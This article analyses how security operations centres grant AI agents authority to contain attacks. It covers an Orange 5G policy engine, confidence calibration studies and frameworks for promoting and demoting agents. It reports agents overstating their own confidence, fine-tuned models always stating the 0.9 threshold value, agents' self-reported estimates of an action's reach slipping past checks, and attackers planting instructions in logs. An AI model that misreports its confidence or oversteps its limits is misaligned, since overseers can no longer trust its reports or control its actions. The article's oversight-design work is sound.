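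The agents that CrowdStrike announced in September 2026 also propose response actions along with their verdicts, which is useful to an analyst who reviews them. But a customer that lets the agents choose the action and runs the workflow without approval is relying on a skill that the 98% figure doesn't measure.

### Comparing actions with analysts' choices

Published evidence covers agents' verdicts on alerts far more than their response actions. Neither CrowdStrike's agreement rate nor the AACT study compares proposed containment actions with the ones analysts chose. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers from January 2023 to March 2026 and concludes that researchers have built agents that can act but have not yet bounded their authority or made their behavior auditable.

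In *AgentSOC*, Roy and Singh (2026) designed an agent that chooses between containment options by weighing how well each would stop an attack against how much it would disrupt the business. Their evaluation is conceptual, so it can't show how often analysts would have chosen the same option.

*A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a language-model assistant called CyberAlly that first filtered alerts and advised analysts. It later worked semi-autonomously on early containment, while senior analysts still made the final decisions. The share of tickets created automatically rose from 10% to 75%, and response times fell by over 60%. These results suggest the assistant saved time, but a fast response can still isolate the wrong machine.

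CrowdStrike may already have much of the data for a proper comparison, since it says every triage, escalation and remediation action by Falcon Complete's analysts helps to train its agents. It could run an agent on past attacks without showing it what the analysts did, then count how often the agent would have contained the same machines and accounts. If CrowdStrike published the results by type of action, customers would learn much more about automatic containment than they would from another figure for verdicts.

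A company could do the same on a small scale. Before seeing the agent's proposal for each confirmed attack, the analyst would write down what to contain, how, and when. The company would also have to record every containment the agent proposed for a harmless alert, since an agent that does well on real attacks could still isolate too many uncompromised machines.

An agent and an analyst can choose different actions that both work, since isolating a laptop and disabling its user's account may each stop the same intruder. When their choices differ, a reviewer who didn't handle the incident should judge whether the agent's action would have worked and what it would have interrupted. Suppose the agent recognizes 49 of 50 attacks. It proposes the same containment as the analyst in 35 of them and something different in 14, and the reviewer finds 9 of the 14 equally good. The agent then has the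 right verdict in 98% of the attacks but an acceptable action in only 44, or 88%.

The reviewer would then examine the five bad proposals. If the agent proposed isolating a server in all five, the company might keep requiring approval for servers and continue testing the agent on laptops.

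## A telecom operator's written limits on what agents may do alone

An agent that recognizes attacks well may still propose harmful responses, so a company may want to check each proposal against fixed limits before acting on it. In InfoQ's *Multi-Agent AI for Production Security Operations* (July 2026), Willem Berroubache, a security architect at the French telecom operator Orange, describes a system that does this. It protects a 5G core, the central part of a mobile network, which customers' data passes through. A mistaken containment there could disconnect thousands of customers, whereas isolating the wrong laptop stops one employee from working.

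It is unclear how fully the system is in use. In June, Berroubache wrote for CNCF, the foundation behind much open-source cloud software, that it was still in development and being rolled out, but the July article calls it "a current production pattern".

### From proposal to decision

Several language-model agents divide the work. A triage agent examines unusual activity, and if it finds a new pattern, one agent writes a detection rule while another proposes a containment action. The containment agent can look up the network's layout and the results of past responses but can't change anything itself. A reviewer agent passes each proposal to Open Policy Agent (OPA), a program that applies rules written as code. OPA returns a decision to execute the action, reject it, or escalate it to an analyst. The analyst receives the agents' reasoning in a chat channel and can approve or dismiss the action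 there. Berroubache does not say what happens if nobody answers.

The operator put the rules in OPA rather than in the reviewer agent's prompt, where a language model would have to judge safety afresh each time. OPA always gives the same answer to the same input, and engineers can test a rule before it takes effect. The numerical limits are in a separate file, so the security team, which owns the policy, can tighten a limit without editing the rules. A second program, Kyverno, then checks changes to the cluster of machines that runs the software, and can block a change even if OPA approved it. One of the published Kyverno rules is meant to catch agents that fix a connection problem by opening a network to traffic from anywhere.

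These limits don't govern the first step, in which a statistical model called an isolation forest filters network activity by comparing it with past traffic. Activity that looks normal enough never reaches the agents, so the filter can dismiss an attack without any review. Berroubache doesn't report what share of attacks this filter misses. In Canale's simulated company, an isolation forest found 36% of attacks and raised 270 false alarms a day, although 5G traffic may suit the method better. The operator can also make the filter pass less activity to the agents when they are overloaded, which an attacker might exploit by generating enough unusual traffic to hide a subtler attack.

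### Three proposals

The published limits depend on the type of action:

| Action | Largest reach | Lowest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy a detection rule | 0.5% | 0.7 |
| Change a configuration | 0.3% | 0.8 |
| Contain an attack | 0.2% | 0.9 |

Reach, which Berroubache calls blast radius, is the share of customer traffic that an action could affect if it goes wrong. Confidence is the proposing agent's estimate of the chance that its proposal is correct. The sample code goes through these rules in order and stops at the first that applies:

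1. Reject a configuration change that the reviewer could not validate.
2. Escalate any action on a named sensitive element of the network.
3. Reject an action whose reach is above the limit.
4. Execute an action if its reach and confidence are within the limits and it is reversible.
5. Escalate everything else.

Here are three invented containment proposals for a part of the network that is not on the sensitive list:

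| Proposal | Reach | Confidence | Reversible | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one suspicious address | 0.05% | 0.94 | Yes | Execute |
| Block the address on weaker evidence | 0.05% | 0.82 | Yes | Escalate |
| Isolate the whole element | 0.6% | 0.97 | Yes | Reject |

The first proposal meets every condition in rule 4. The second has too little confidence to meet them, so only the last rule applies, and it sends the proposal to an analyst. The code gives the reason as "no matching rule", so the analyst has to work out from the agents' reasoning that confidence was too low. The third proposal stops at rule 3 despite its high confidence.

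The last rule is a sensible default that sends an analyst any action that is irreversible or has no estimate of reach or confidence. But the sample code doesn't check whether the numbers make sense. An agent that wrote its confidence as 85 instead of 0.85 would wrongly meet the 0.9 minimum. If it wrote a reach of 10% as 0.10, the code would read it as 0.1% and could let the action run. The reviewer agent could catch such errors when it prepares the input for OPA.

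The sample's sensitive list contains only two elements, one that carries customers' data in Paris and a gateway to other operators' networks. Berroubache's article for CNCF describes a much broader list that includes identity stores and anything that customers use directly. Because the sample lists elements by name, a newly installed one has no protection until somebody adds it. A rule based on the element's role would avoid this, and the input already includes the role.

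The code also checks each action separately, so ten containments that each affect 0.2% of traffic could together affect 2% without breaking any limit. Defender similarly disabled 18 accounts in Enriquez's test through separate decisions. For an operator with 20 million customers, even 0.2% of traffic would represent about 40,000 of them if they all used the network equally. If the operator measures traffic by volume, the limit could also understate the harm of interrupting emergency calls, which use very little data.

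### Rejecting a proposal or asking a person

Berroubache's sample code rejects the third proposal because its reach is too large, although according to both articles such an action goes to an analyst. Under the written rule, an analyst could decide whether stopping the attack was worth disrupting 0.6% of traffic. The code instead leaves the element connected, and the analyst may never learn of a threat that the agent was 97% sure of. If the element were on the sensitive list, rule 2 would apply first and send the same proposal to an analyst.

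The operator's real policy may differ from the sample, or the reviewer agent may tell analysts about rejections separately. Otherwise, the operator could fix this by changing "reject" to "escalate" in rule 3. The mismatch would be easier to find in code than in a prompt, because a test could submit a containment with too large a reach and check that OPA escalates it.

*PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) provides some evidence of the harm a rejection can do when nobody takes over. In this system, an agent investigates with a limited number of database searches and submits a structured report. A separate program then blocks an address only if the report contains the required fields and requests an action on the agent's approved list.

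They tested this on a simulated ransomware intrusion in a small company network. One agent looked for the attacker's control channel and another looked for data theft. Each agent ran three times with each of three models, for 18 trials.

| Outcome | Trials | Machines infected | Files stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid report, address blocked | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| No usable report | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Valid report, attack not confirmed | 1 | 7 | 4 |

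In three of the four trials without a usable report, GPT-4o mini wrote its analysis in prose. In the other, Claude 3.5 Haiku produced eight well-formed reports during its investigation but left the report out of its final answer. The program was right not to guess which address to block, but the attack then ran to completion. The last rule in the 5G policy would escalate these cases, giving an analyst a chance to stop the attack.

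Recording each kind of failure separately helps a team decide what to fix. If a report is missing, the team needs a better prompt or a different model. After a wrong "no attack" decision, it needs to look more closely at the evidence and the model's judgment. Barbieri and colleagues also named classes for failures that did not occur in the trials, such as requesting a forbidden action or running out of searches.

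All 13 blocks applied to the attacker's address and port, and came between 26 and 76 seconds after the agent received its first prompt. In one trial, the agent did not block legitimate monitoring traffic that was going to the same address through another port. But every trial contained an attack, so the experiment can't show how often the agents would block legitimate traffic on an ordinary day. Barbieri and colleagues also ran no trials without the structured report, so they can't show that requiring it improves the agents' decisions.

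### The agent's estimates of its own proposal

The proposing agent supplies two of the four values on which the 5G policy depends:

| Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Reach | The proposing agent's estimate |
| Confidence | The proposing agent's estimate |
| Reversibility | The type of action |
| Whether a configuration change is valid | The reviewer |

Berroubache leaves the last value to the reviewer so that no agent can vouch for the safety of a change it proposed itself. The same reasoning applies to reach and confidence. If the agent reports a reach of 0.1% and a confidence of 0.95, a reversible containment of any element not on the sensitive list will run, even if the containment would affect 5% of traffic and is probably wrong. An agent could report such values without being malicious, either because it misread the network or because an intruder planted misleading text in the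 logs it reads.

Agents are often poor judges of their own work. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then asked fresh agents running on the same models how likely each patch was to be correct. GPT-5.2 Codex predicted 73% success on average, but only 35% of its patches worked. For Gemini 3 Pro the figures were 77% and 22%. These were coding tasks and the models are no longer the latest, so the gap may be smaller for a current security agent, but the operator would have to measure it.

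Canale found a more extreme problem in a simulation where a model could close an alert only if its confidence was at least 0.9, the same threshold that the 5G policy sets for containment. The small models that Canale had fine-tuned gave a confidence of exactly 0.9 on every answer, because their training examples always contained that number. The threshold therefore blocked none of their answers.

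Even with honest estimates, the right threshold depends on costs, as it does for unanswered requests. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that acting is cheaper than escalating when p, the chance that the proposal is correct, is above 1 − E/W, where E is the cost of escalating and W the cost of acting wrongly. A threshold of 0.9 is therefore right if a wrong containment costs ten times as much as an escalation, for example $100,000 against $10,000 in the 5G core. An analyst's time costs far less than $10,000, but escalating could cost that much if an attack does damage while the analyst decides. If analysts answer quickly and escalating costs $500, the threshold should be 0.995.

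This calculation needs the true value of p. An agent that overstates its chance of being right by 15 percentage points will state a confidence of 0.9 when the real chance is 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predicting human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. They inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition, but some models mostly underestimated it. Replacing the model behind an agent can therefore change how often the agent is right when it states a confidence of 0.9, even if nobody edits the policy.

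### What calibration would add

An agent is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the proposals to which it assigns a confidence of 0.9 turn out to be correct. The operator could check this by comparing the agent's past estimates with reviewers' later verdicts. With invented results for 400 containment proposals:

| Stated confidence | Proposals | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 200 | 92% |
| 0.92 | 100 | 78% |
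| 0.85 | 100 | 70% |

The first two groups pass the 0.9 threshold. Together they contain 184 + 78 = 262 correct proposals out of 300, or 87%. If the operator replaces each stated confidence with the share of proposals in that group that were correct, only the first group passes. The proposals that run are then 92% correct, but analysts have to handle 100 more, of which 78 were correct.

A common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share correct, weighted by the number of cases in each group. In this example it is

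(200 × 0.05 + 100 × 0.14 + 100 × 0.15) / 400 ≈ 0.10

An operator can also train the agent to give better confidence estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for stating confidence close to its actual results on household tasks in a text-based game. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The model mostly learned to recognize which tasks it would fail, and was less able to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A security agent trained this way might learn that its proposals for a certain kind of equipment are often wrong, without being able to tell which of those proposals are wrong.

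Calibration also can't supply information that the original estimates lack. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' stated confidence is useful for ranking cases but needs correcting before anyone treats it as a probability. Sometimes even the ranking is poor. Kaddour and colleagues found that a simple statistical correction cut GPT-5.2 Codex's calibration error to just 0.01, but the model had rated a working patch above a failed one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its corrected estimates would mostly lie fairly close to its average success rate of 35%. An agent like this would almost never reach 0.9, so nearly every proposal would go to an analyst, which is safe but removes most of the benefit of automation.

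A model that is well calibrated on average may also exceed a particular error limit. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (Nandakishore, 2026) studied a small model that answers fixed questions about business cases, including security incidents. The model was underconfident, and a single correction reduced its calibration error from 0.204 to 0.037 on cases not used to fit it. However, the study's preset selection procedure chose a more flexible correction, which fitted the calibration cases too closely. The confidence threshold then missed its target of at most 10% errors among accepted answers, and some confidently wrong security decisions were accepted. The 5G operator should therefore measure errors among the containments that pass its threshold, as well as average calibration.

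### Estimates from outside the agent

A second opinion on confidence is most useful if it doesn't rely on the same model. Canale calculated a risk score for each alert from the detection signals and sent any alert scoring 0.9 or more straight to analysts. Over three simulated runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's verdict, because of their score or because they had triggered a rare and severe signal. The other 25 depended on the model, and Gemini 4 missed none of them. In three further runs, it missed 4 of 23 such attacks. These rules limited which alerts the model could close, but an operator could similarly require a high risk score from separate software before an agent's containment action runs.

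Having a second agent look for faults takes fewer resources, but the check is less independent if both agents use the same model. Kaddour and colleagues found that telling reviewing agents to look for bugs before estimating success greatly reduced their overconfidence but didn't eliminate it. The share of failed patches that the reviewers rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%.

Reach is easier to estimate independently because much of it is measurable. The reviewer could look up how much traffic is passing through an element instead of relying on the proposing agent's figure. However, other parts of the network may depend on an element that carries little traffic. For example, a server that checks subscribers' identities handles little data, but isolating it could stop phones from connecting. The reviewer therefore also needs a map of these dependencies.

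*SENTINEL-RL* proposes testing each containment action on a simplified copy of the network before applying it, to catch knock-on failures such as losing DNS because the only working server was quarantined. The design also sorts actions into three tiers. Collecting data needs no approval, reversible containment such as quarantining a mailbox needs approval from a second agent, and disconnecting a machine needs approval from a person. Elsewhere, the paper contradicts the middle tier by requiring a person to approve every change to the infrastructure.

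The experiment tested detection on eight days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory that the system had not seen in training. The system found 87% of the labeled attack activity, and 91% of its flags were correct. It gave analysts a recommendation in a median of 6.3 seconds. The system had learned which evidence to collect and when to reach a verdict, so the 91% is little evidence of whether it would contain the right machine. The experiment also did not measure whether the simplified copy predicts failures correctly.

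The AgentSOC design by Roy and Singh uses a map of the network to check a language model's explanations of an alert. In their worked example, a finance employee's account requested access to a database server it had never used. The model proposed two kinds of attack and one innocent explanation, a configuration mistake. AgentSOC rejected the innocent explanation because its records showed no service or scheduled task linked to the account. That is reasonable if the records are complete, but an undocumented migration would look the same as an attack.

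AgentSOC then scored three responses with the formula 0.7 × containment − 0.3 × business impact:

| Response | Containment | Business impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the employee's workstation | 0.92 | 0.15 | 0.599 |
| Disable the account | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.498 |
| Keep monitoring | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.105 |

The example barely tests the formula, because isolation beats disabling the account on both containment and business impact. Monitoring would rank first only if the company gave business impact more than five times the weight of containment. The result also depends on impact figures that come from simple assumptions and that nobody has checked against real outages, as with the 5G agent's estimate of reach.

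Roy and Singh tested AgentSOC on 5,000 login events and an artificial network of 50 machines. The process took about half a second, but no action took effect. AgentSOC starts every response in dry-run mode, which records what the software would do and how to undo it. Like a silent trial, this can reveal bad proposals, but it doesn't show what would break if a machine were actually isolated.

### What the operator has reported

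Berroubache reports that the 5G system cut average incident detection and response times by about 40% each. It also generated more than 80 detection rules, which the reviewer agent validated and people spot-checked. Human work per new rule fell from about three hours to 15 minutes. These figures come from the operator's internal benchmark and incident metrics, and compare the system with the previous one on the same kinds of incident.

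The rules may be the most important result, since Berroubache says nobody would have written them otherwise. The 40% figure is harder to interpret without the original times. It also doesn't isolate the time the operator saved by letting containment run without approval, because faster investigation would shorten the response too.

InfoQ's article includes no shadow trial or false containment rate, so readers can't judge whether 0.9 and 0.2% are good limits. The operator could probably find out fairly quickly, because the system handles hundreds of cases a day and its dashboards already track the shares of proposals that it executes, rejects and escalates. Even if only one case a day led to an automatic containment, a month would be enough. If the cases were independent, 29 correct containments in a row would show that at least 90% are right, with about 95% confidence (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047).

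Writing useful limits on reach took several rounds with the security team and more work than expected. Berroubache would now add a separate auditor to check whether each action had the intended effect, and use its findings to adjust the policy. For each containment, the auditor could record the agent's estimate of affected traffic alongside the actual amount, which would show the operator whether the 0.2% limit works in practice.

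The auditor would not prevent the first bad containment, so the operator also needs to test whether an attacker can manipulate the agents' estimates. Berroubache advises treating any safety rule as insufficient until someone has tried to break it. In a September conference talk, Berroubache (2026) listed failures of trust between agents among the problems that arise in real deployments. The 5G policy is vulnerable to such a failure wherever the reviewer accepts another agent's numbers without checking them.

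## Grants of authority that are earned, reviewed and expire

A written limit, such as the 5G operator's 0.2% of traffic, applies to each action an agent proposes, but someone still has to decide when the agent deserves a wider or narrower one. In August 2026 the security specialist Lenny Zeltser published the Security Autonomy Matrix, a table for recording those decisions. In a summary for SANS, Zeltser offers it as a replacement for informal, one-off choices that many security leaders now make. Without such a record, a team has to infer what its agent may do from software settings and the memory of whoever set it up.

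### One row for each workflow

The matrix has a row for every workflow in which an agent's mistake could be costly or hard to reverse. Zeltser's example for isolating devices, with invented values, looks roughly like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent reads data on its own but isolates a device only with approval |
| Accountable person | The SOC manager, with an on-call incident response lead after hours |
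| Gate | An analyst approves each isolation. The lead approves any server, or more than five workstations |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | The agent could isolate a machine the business depends on, so every isolation pages the lead, and the help desk can release the machine in minutes |
| Reconsideration and expiry | Two false isolations in a quarter count against the agent, and a quarter of accurate ones counts in its favor. The row expires on the matrix's default date |

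Zeltser adapted the five levels of autonomy from the levels for self-driving cars. At Manual, a person does everything. At Advisory, the agent only recommends actions, and at Supervised, a person approves each action before the agent takes it. At Conditional, the agent acts alone within set limits, and at Independent, a person only audits its actions afterwards. The biggest jump in authority is from Supervised to Conditional, because a person no longer approves each action. The levels don't include shadow mode, so a silent trial would have to come before the first grant.

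Only the accountable person can raise an agent's level of authority, however good the agent's record. That person also answers for the agent's mistakes, so they should decide more carefully but may take longer.

### Why isolation is a write and killing a process is a delete

Each row sets a separate level for every kind of action the workflow involves:

| Kind of action | Example | Cost of a mistake |
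|---|---|---|
| Read | Search logs | Changes nothing, but may expose data |
| Write | Isolate a device or disable an account | Recoverable at a price, once someone notices |
| Send | Email an employee | Nobody can unsend it |
| Spend | Use up cloud quota | The money may be gone before anyone looks |
| Delete | Kill a process or purge a mailbox | May be permanent |

To tell a write from a delete, the team lists every change the action makes inside the system the agent is working in. The action is a write if the agent can undo all of those changes there, with its existing authority and without a saved copy. Otherwise, it is a delete.

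Isolating the accountant's laptop changes only its network connection, which the agent can restore. Killing a process destroys the data it held in memory, and restarting the program doesn't recover that data, which may have been the only evidence of what an intruder did.

Quarantining a file also counts as a delete, because restoring the file requires the copy in quarantine. Microsoft defended its move to automatic file removal partly by pointing out that files could be restored this way. Zeltser would record the ability to restore as a safeguard but would still class quarantining as a delete. Otherwise a team could relabel any dangerous action as safer by adding a recovery step, and the label would be wrong if the quarantine failed or had already discarded its copies.

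That is a good reason for a strict test, but the resulting classes are a poor guide to how much harm a mistake would do. Security Boulevard's *Agentic AI in the SOC* (2026) suggests automating the revocation of login sessions first, because it is fast and usually reversible. Under Zeltser's test, revocation would probably be a delete because the agent can't restore a session it has ended, even though the user can just sign in again. Isolating a payroll server is a write, even if it interrupts a payment run and costs $200,000.

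The matrix deals with this by allowing the same class of action to have different levels in different workflows. Leaders weigh the blast radius of a mistake against how quickly someone can reverse it. An action's class can also depend on the machine. For example, if a device behind a web proxy can't recover from isolation, isolating it would fail the test for a write.

An action that combines several classes gets the lowest authority level among them. Suppose the agent may isolate laptops without approval but needs approval to email anyone outside the security team. If its workflow isolates an accountant's laptop and emails her an explanation in one step, the isolation has to wait until someone approves the email. The team should make these separate steps so that the email doesn't delay the isolation.

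### A clean quarter and two mistakes

Under the sample row, when a detector finds ransomware on the accountant's laptop at 02:11, the agent prepares the isolation and a person approves it. If the agent's isolations are accurate for a full quarter, it can be moved up to Conditional. It could then isolate the laptop by itself if the detection is high-confidence and the incident involves no more than five workstations. Isolating a sixth workstation or any server would still require the incident response lead's approval. Two false isolations in a quarter would be grounds for moving the agent back to Supervised.

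If a phishing email infects 15 laptops, the agent can isolate five and has to ask about the other ten. The cap protects the company from a large mistake, but in a large attack it leaves most of the infected laptops connected while the agent waits for an answer, so the company still needs to decide what happens if the lead is asleep. The cap also applies to each incident separately, so a faulty detector that reports 100 healthy laptops as 100 incidents could get all of them isolated unless the company adds an hourly limit.

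Zeltser presents the numbers as examples, without a study behind them. They can still be checked against the hypothetical company from the shadow trial, whose agent proposes 60 workstation isolations a quarter. If the cases are independent and every isolation goes ahead, the chances are:

| Share of isolations that are wrong | Chance of a clean quarter | Chance of two or more false isolations |
|---|---|---|
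| 1% | 55% | 12% |
| 2% | 30% | 34% |
| 5% | 5% | 81% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 99% |

At this volume the rules work fairly well. An agent that is wrong 5% of the time will rarely earn the promotion, and will soon lose it if it does. But a very good agent, wrong only 1% of the time, has about a 64% chance of being demoted at least once over two years.

The same rules are much weaker at a smaller company with six isolations a quarter. An agent that is wrong 10% of the time has a 53% chance of making no false isolations in a quarter and only an 11% chance of making two or more. The company should therefore require a minimum number of cases for promotion as well as a length of time. The demotion rule is easier to defend at low volume because it can also limit harm. A company may be unwilling to accept two false isolations a quarter, whatever they imply about the agent's accuracy.

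Human approval also distorts the record. Suppose the agent proposes 70 isolations, and analysts reject 10 that would have been wrong and approve the other 60, which are all correct. One in seven of the agent's proposals was wrong, and nobody would stop such mistakes once it acts alone, yet it would earn its promotion under a literal reading of the row. The SOC manager needs to count the rejected proposals as errors. A mistaken proposal that a tired analyst approved should count too, but someone has to discover the mistake first.

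An agent could also have an accurate quarter by isolating three obviously infected machines and ignoring ten subtler attacks. Neither condition in the row counts missed attacks. The company could add a condition that does, such as an attack spreading from a machine the agent had examined and left connected.

Some of what the agent reads comes from attackers, which is another reason for caution. Where an agent reads untrusted text, Zeltser advises having people approve any action whose mistakes would be harmful or hard to reverse, or tightening the agent's limits. An isolation agent reads emails and logs like those in which Barnes planted instructions, so the five-workstation cap may matter more than the agent's error-free quarter.

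### Expiry and the return to human approval

Every row has an expiry date, like the end dates security teams already put on policy exceptions. Zeltser suggests matching the default period to a cycle the organization already follows, such as an annual policy review, and using shorter periods where a mistake could do more damage. One sample row, for an agent that turns off unused firewall rules, expires after six months.

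Expiry is useful because the other conditions depend on someone noticing an event. If the help desk releases wrongly isolated laptops and tells nobody, the count of false isolations stays at zero. An expiry date makes the accountable person look at the record anyway.

If nobody renews the row in time, every permission above Supervised drops to Supervised. The workflow can continue, but a person has to approve each action that the agent used to take alone, including searches. At the hypothetical company, an agent that runs 10 searches on each of 400 alerts would generate 4,000 approval requests a month, which would take about 33 hours to answer at 30 seconds each.

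Zeltser intends the friction to make the accountable person renew the row promptly, revise it or retire the agent. It could just as easily make her renew the row without reading anything. To catch this, Zeltser recommends tracking how many renewals have no recorded evidence, but a person in a hurry can attach a chart she hasn't studied. A company could reduce the pressure by letting low-risk searches continue and requiring approval only for actions that change something. It would then have to accept some risk of an attacker tricking the agent into searching for sensitive data.

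Falling back to approval also assumes that someone is available to approve. If the row expires on a Friday evening because nobody renewed it, and the company has nobody on call, the agent will stop isolating machines until Monday. An expiry date on a Tuesday morning, with a reminder a month earlier, would avoid most of this. Analysts also need to stay in practice, because a team that hasn't judged an isolation for a year may not do it well when it gets the job back. NIST advises incident handlers to keep the ability to contain attacks manually.

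A significant change to the agent's model or version also reopens the decision because, as Zeltser explains for SANS, the agent earned its autonomy under the previous version. Barnes found large differences in restraint between the models tested, which supports this rule.

The rule is harder to apply when a vendor runs the agent and updates it without notice. The customer could ask for advance notice in the contract, but would also have to decide which changes are significant. If each new version needed a clean quarter and the vendor released one every three months, the agent would never act alone. Replaying saved cases through the new version, as in a shadow trial, would be quicker.

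### Other rules for promotion and demotion

Rob Fuller's Standing Authority Matrix is simpler. It lists "small and reversible by design" actions that software may take at machine speed without asking. Each has a named approver and a documented way to roll it back. Any other action waits for a person. Zeltser and Fuller independently arrived at the idea of approving such actions in advance.

Fuller's list is mainly about whether the action is safe rather than how far the agent has progressed. That suits an action such as blocking a domain nobody uses, where even frequent errors do little damage. It is less useful for an action that is acceptable only if the agent is usually right, such as isolating a server.

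Josh Woodruff's Agentic Trust Framework gives much more weight to the agent's record. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) sets out four levels, named after jobs, with minimum requirements for reaching each one:

| Level | What the agent may do | Time at previous level | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Observe and report | None | None |
| Junior | Act after a person approves | 2 weeks | None |
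| Senior | Act alone within limits, then notify people | 4 weeks | Over 95% |
| Principal | Act alone within an approved domain | 8 weeks | Over 99% |

An agent must pass five gates to be promoted. One includes accuracy and time among its criteria, and the others cover security testing, business value, incidents and approval by named stakeholders. Every promotion requires a record with no critical incidents. Promotion to Principal also requires adversarial testing and a risk committee's approval. The framework lists autonomous response to security incidents as work for a Principal.

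The requirement for Senior appears in two forms, once as accuracy above 95% and once as people accepting more than 95% of the agent's recommendations. These can differ, because an analyst who approves everything gives the agent a perfect acceptance rate even if some recommendations are wrong. Approval fatigue, which the Cloud Security Alliance lists as a risk at the Junior level, could therefore speed up the agent's promotion.

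The minimum times are also too short to produce many cases. At 20 proposed isolations a month, the hypothetical company would see about 18 in four weeks, so a single rejection would put the agent below 95%. In eight weeks it would see about 37, and the agent could exceed 99% only by getting all of them right. Even then, its true error rate could be as high as 8%. The framework would be more convincing if it specified a number of cases for each kind of action.

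Its one example comes from an unnamed healthcare IT team that had a near miss with an automated workflow with too many permissions. The team kept an agent read-only for two weeks, then spent four weeks reviewing its recommendations and approved more than 95% of them without changes. The account reports faster operations but gives no figures. It ends before the agent acts alone, so it is evidence that people found the recommendations acceptable, but not that autonomy was safe.

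The framework's demotion rules are stricter than Zeltser's. According to RuleMesh's *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026), one critical incident at any level sends the agent back to Intern, and three minor incidents in an evaluation period lower it by one level. Changing the underlying model resets the evaluation completely. Since an agent needs at least 14 weeks to go from Intern to Principal, one that received a new model every quarter could never reach Principal.

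Zeltser's approach would reduce the agent's authority only for the affected kind of action in the affected workflow. If the agent wrongly isolated the payroll server, it would lose its authority to isolate machines but could go on cleaning up phishing emails. Woodruff's would limit the whole agent to observing and reporting. The better response depends on the cause. A bad rule for recognizing servers is a local fault, but if an intruder has taken control of the agent, every permission it holds is dangerous. A team could suspend all the agent's permissions at first and restore the unrelated ones once it knows what happened.

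*The CSA Agentic Trust Framework*, a critique aimed at security leaders, objects that the framework's monitoring detects bad behavior only after the agent has acted. That is true of monitoring, and demoting the agent can't undo its first mistake. But the framework also calls for lists of permitted actions and limits on the impact of each one, which apply before the agent acts. The framework is still developing, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (June 2026), a paper on putting it into practice, has an open peer review tag.

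Some developers have built promotion rules into software. Agent Control Plane, a project not specific to security, requires a person to approve every action until an agent has completed 50 actions and reached 92% accuracy. An agent that got 46 of 50 right would qualify, although its true error rate could be as high as about 17%.

The project also includes a two-point buffer so that agents near the boundary don't move back and forth between levels. An agent that needs 92% accuracy for its level keeps that level until its accuracy falls two points lower. The buffer is sensible but small. If the software measured accuracy over the last 50 actions, two points would be a single action, and an agent whose true accuracy was 92% would score 88% or less about one time in five by chance. AWS describes a similar design, in which agents gain permissions through sustained reliability and lose them when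 their performance declines. Automatic demotion is fairly safe, since a wrong one only creates work, but automatic promotion would remove the accountable person whom Zeltser's matrix puts in charge.

Security companies offer looser rules. Ontinue's *When Attacks Move in Seconds* lists five gates, including reliability and the impact of the response, and a team that answers "no" at any gate must stop until it has fixed the gap. *Automated Response Playbook Criteria* calls for high-confidence triggers, a way to undo the action where possible, and human oversight for critical systems. UnderDefense (2026) accepts that automatic containment can work very well for narrow, reversible actions but says analysts should govern the rest.

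These questions are reasonable to ask before a rollout, but they don't establish how good an agent has to be. A numerical rule of thumb can be worse if it measures the wrong thing. If a provider required 90% agreement with analysts over 30 to 60 days, an agent that called every alert harmless at the hypothetical company would pass with 95%.

### What organizations permit

Many organizations appear to have granted authority without much of this structure. In the 2026 SANS AI Survey, 41% said they used generative AI for security work under strict policy, and 39% said their use was informal, with no policy. The question was about using AI, not containment, so even a strict policy may not cover who can let an agent isolate a server.

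*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 70% of organizations let agents act without a person's approval, but only 49% can audit everything their agents do. If both figures cover the same organizations, at least 21% of them (70% + 51% − 100%) allow unapproved actions and can't audit everything their agents do. Those organizations couldn't reliably count an agent's false isolations over a quarter, so a decision to renew its authority based on its record would rely on incomplete data.

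The 70% is far higher than the 14% of security professionals who told Darktrace that AI in their SOC could act independently. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because an organization might let an agent file support tickets without approval but never let one disable an account. A more useful survey would cover specific actions, such as isolating a workstation, isolating a server and closing an alert, and the evidence behind each permission.

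Standards bodies have started working on agents' permissions. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to Invicti's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), and has separately explored how existing identity and authorization standards could apply to agents. Such standards can establish which agent is acting and what it may access, but a company also needs to decide how much evidence it needs before changing that access.

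In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, Sato points out that an agent that has completed 200 successful sessions holds the same credential as one deployed today. Sato proposes that recommendations about an agent's authority should change with cryptographically verified evidence of its behavior. Sato also observes that people lose trust in a colleague who goes months without demonstrating a skill. That principle would be useful for server isolation, where an agent may go a month or more between cases. Verified records would prevent someone from inventing successful isolations, though they can't show whether the isolated machines were really under attack.

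### When the software can't enforce the record

A rule that requires approval for deletes has no effect if the agent's credentials let it delete without approval. Zeltser acknowledges that few products can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run. Permissions also differ between email services. Outlook grants sending separately from reading and writing. Gmail has a send-only permission, but its broader permissions combine sending with reading.

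Security products have the same problem. Defender's device-group setting applies one level to both isolation and quarantine, though a company might well want different levels because, in Zeltser's terms, isolation is a write and quarantine is a delete.

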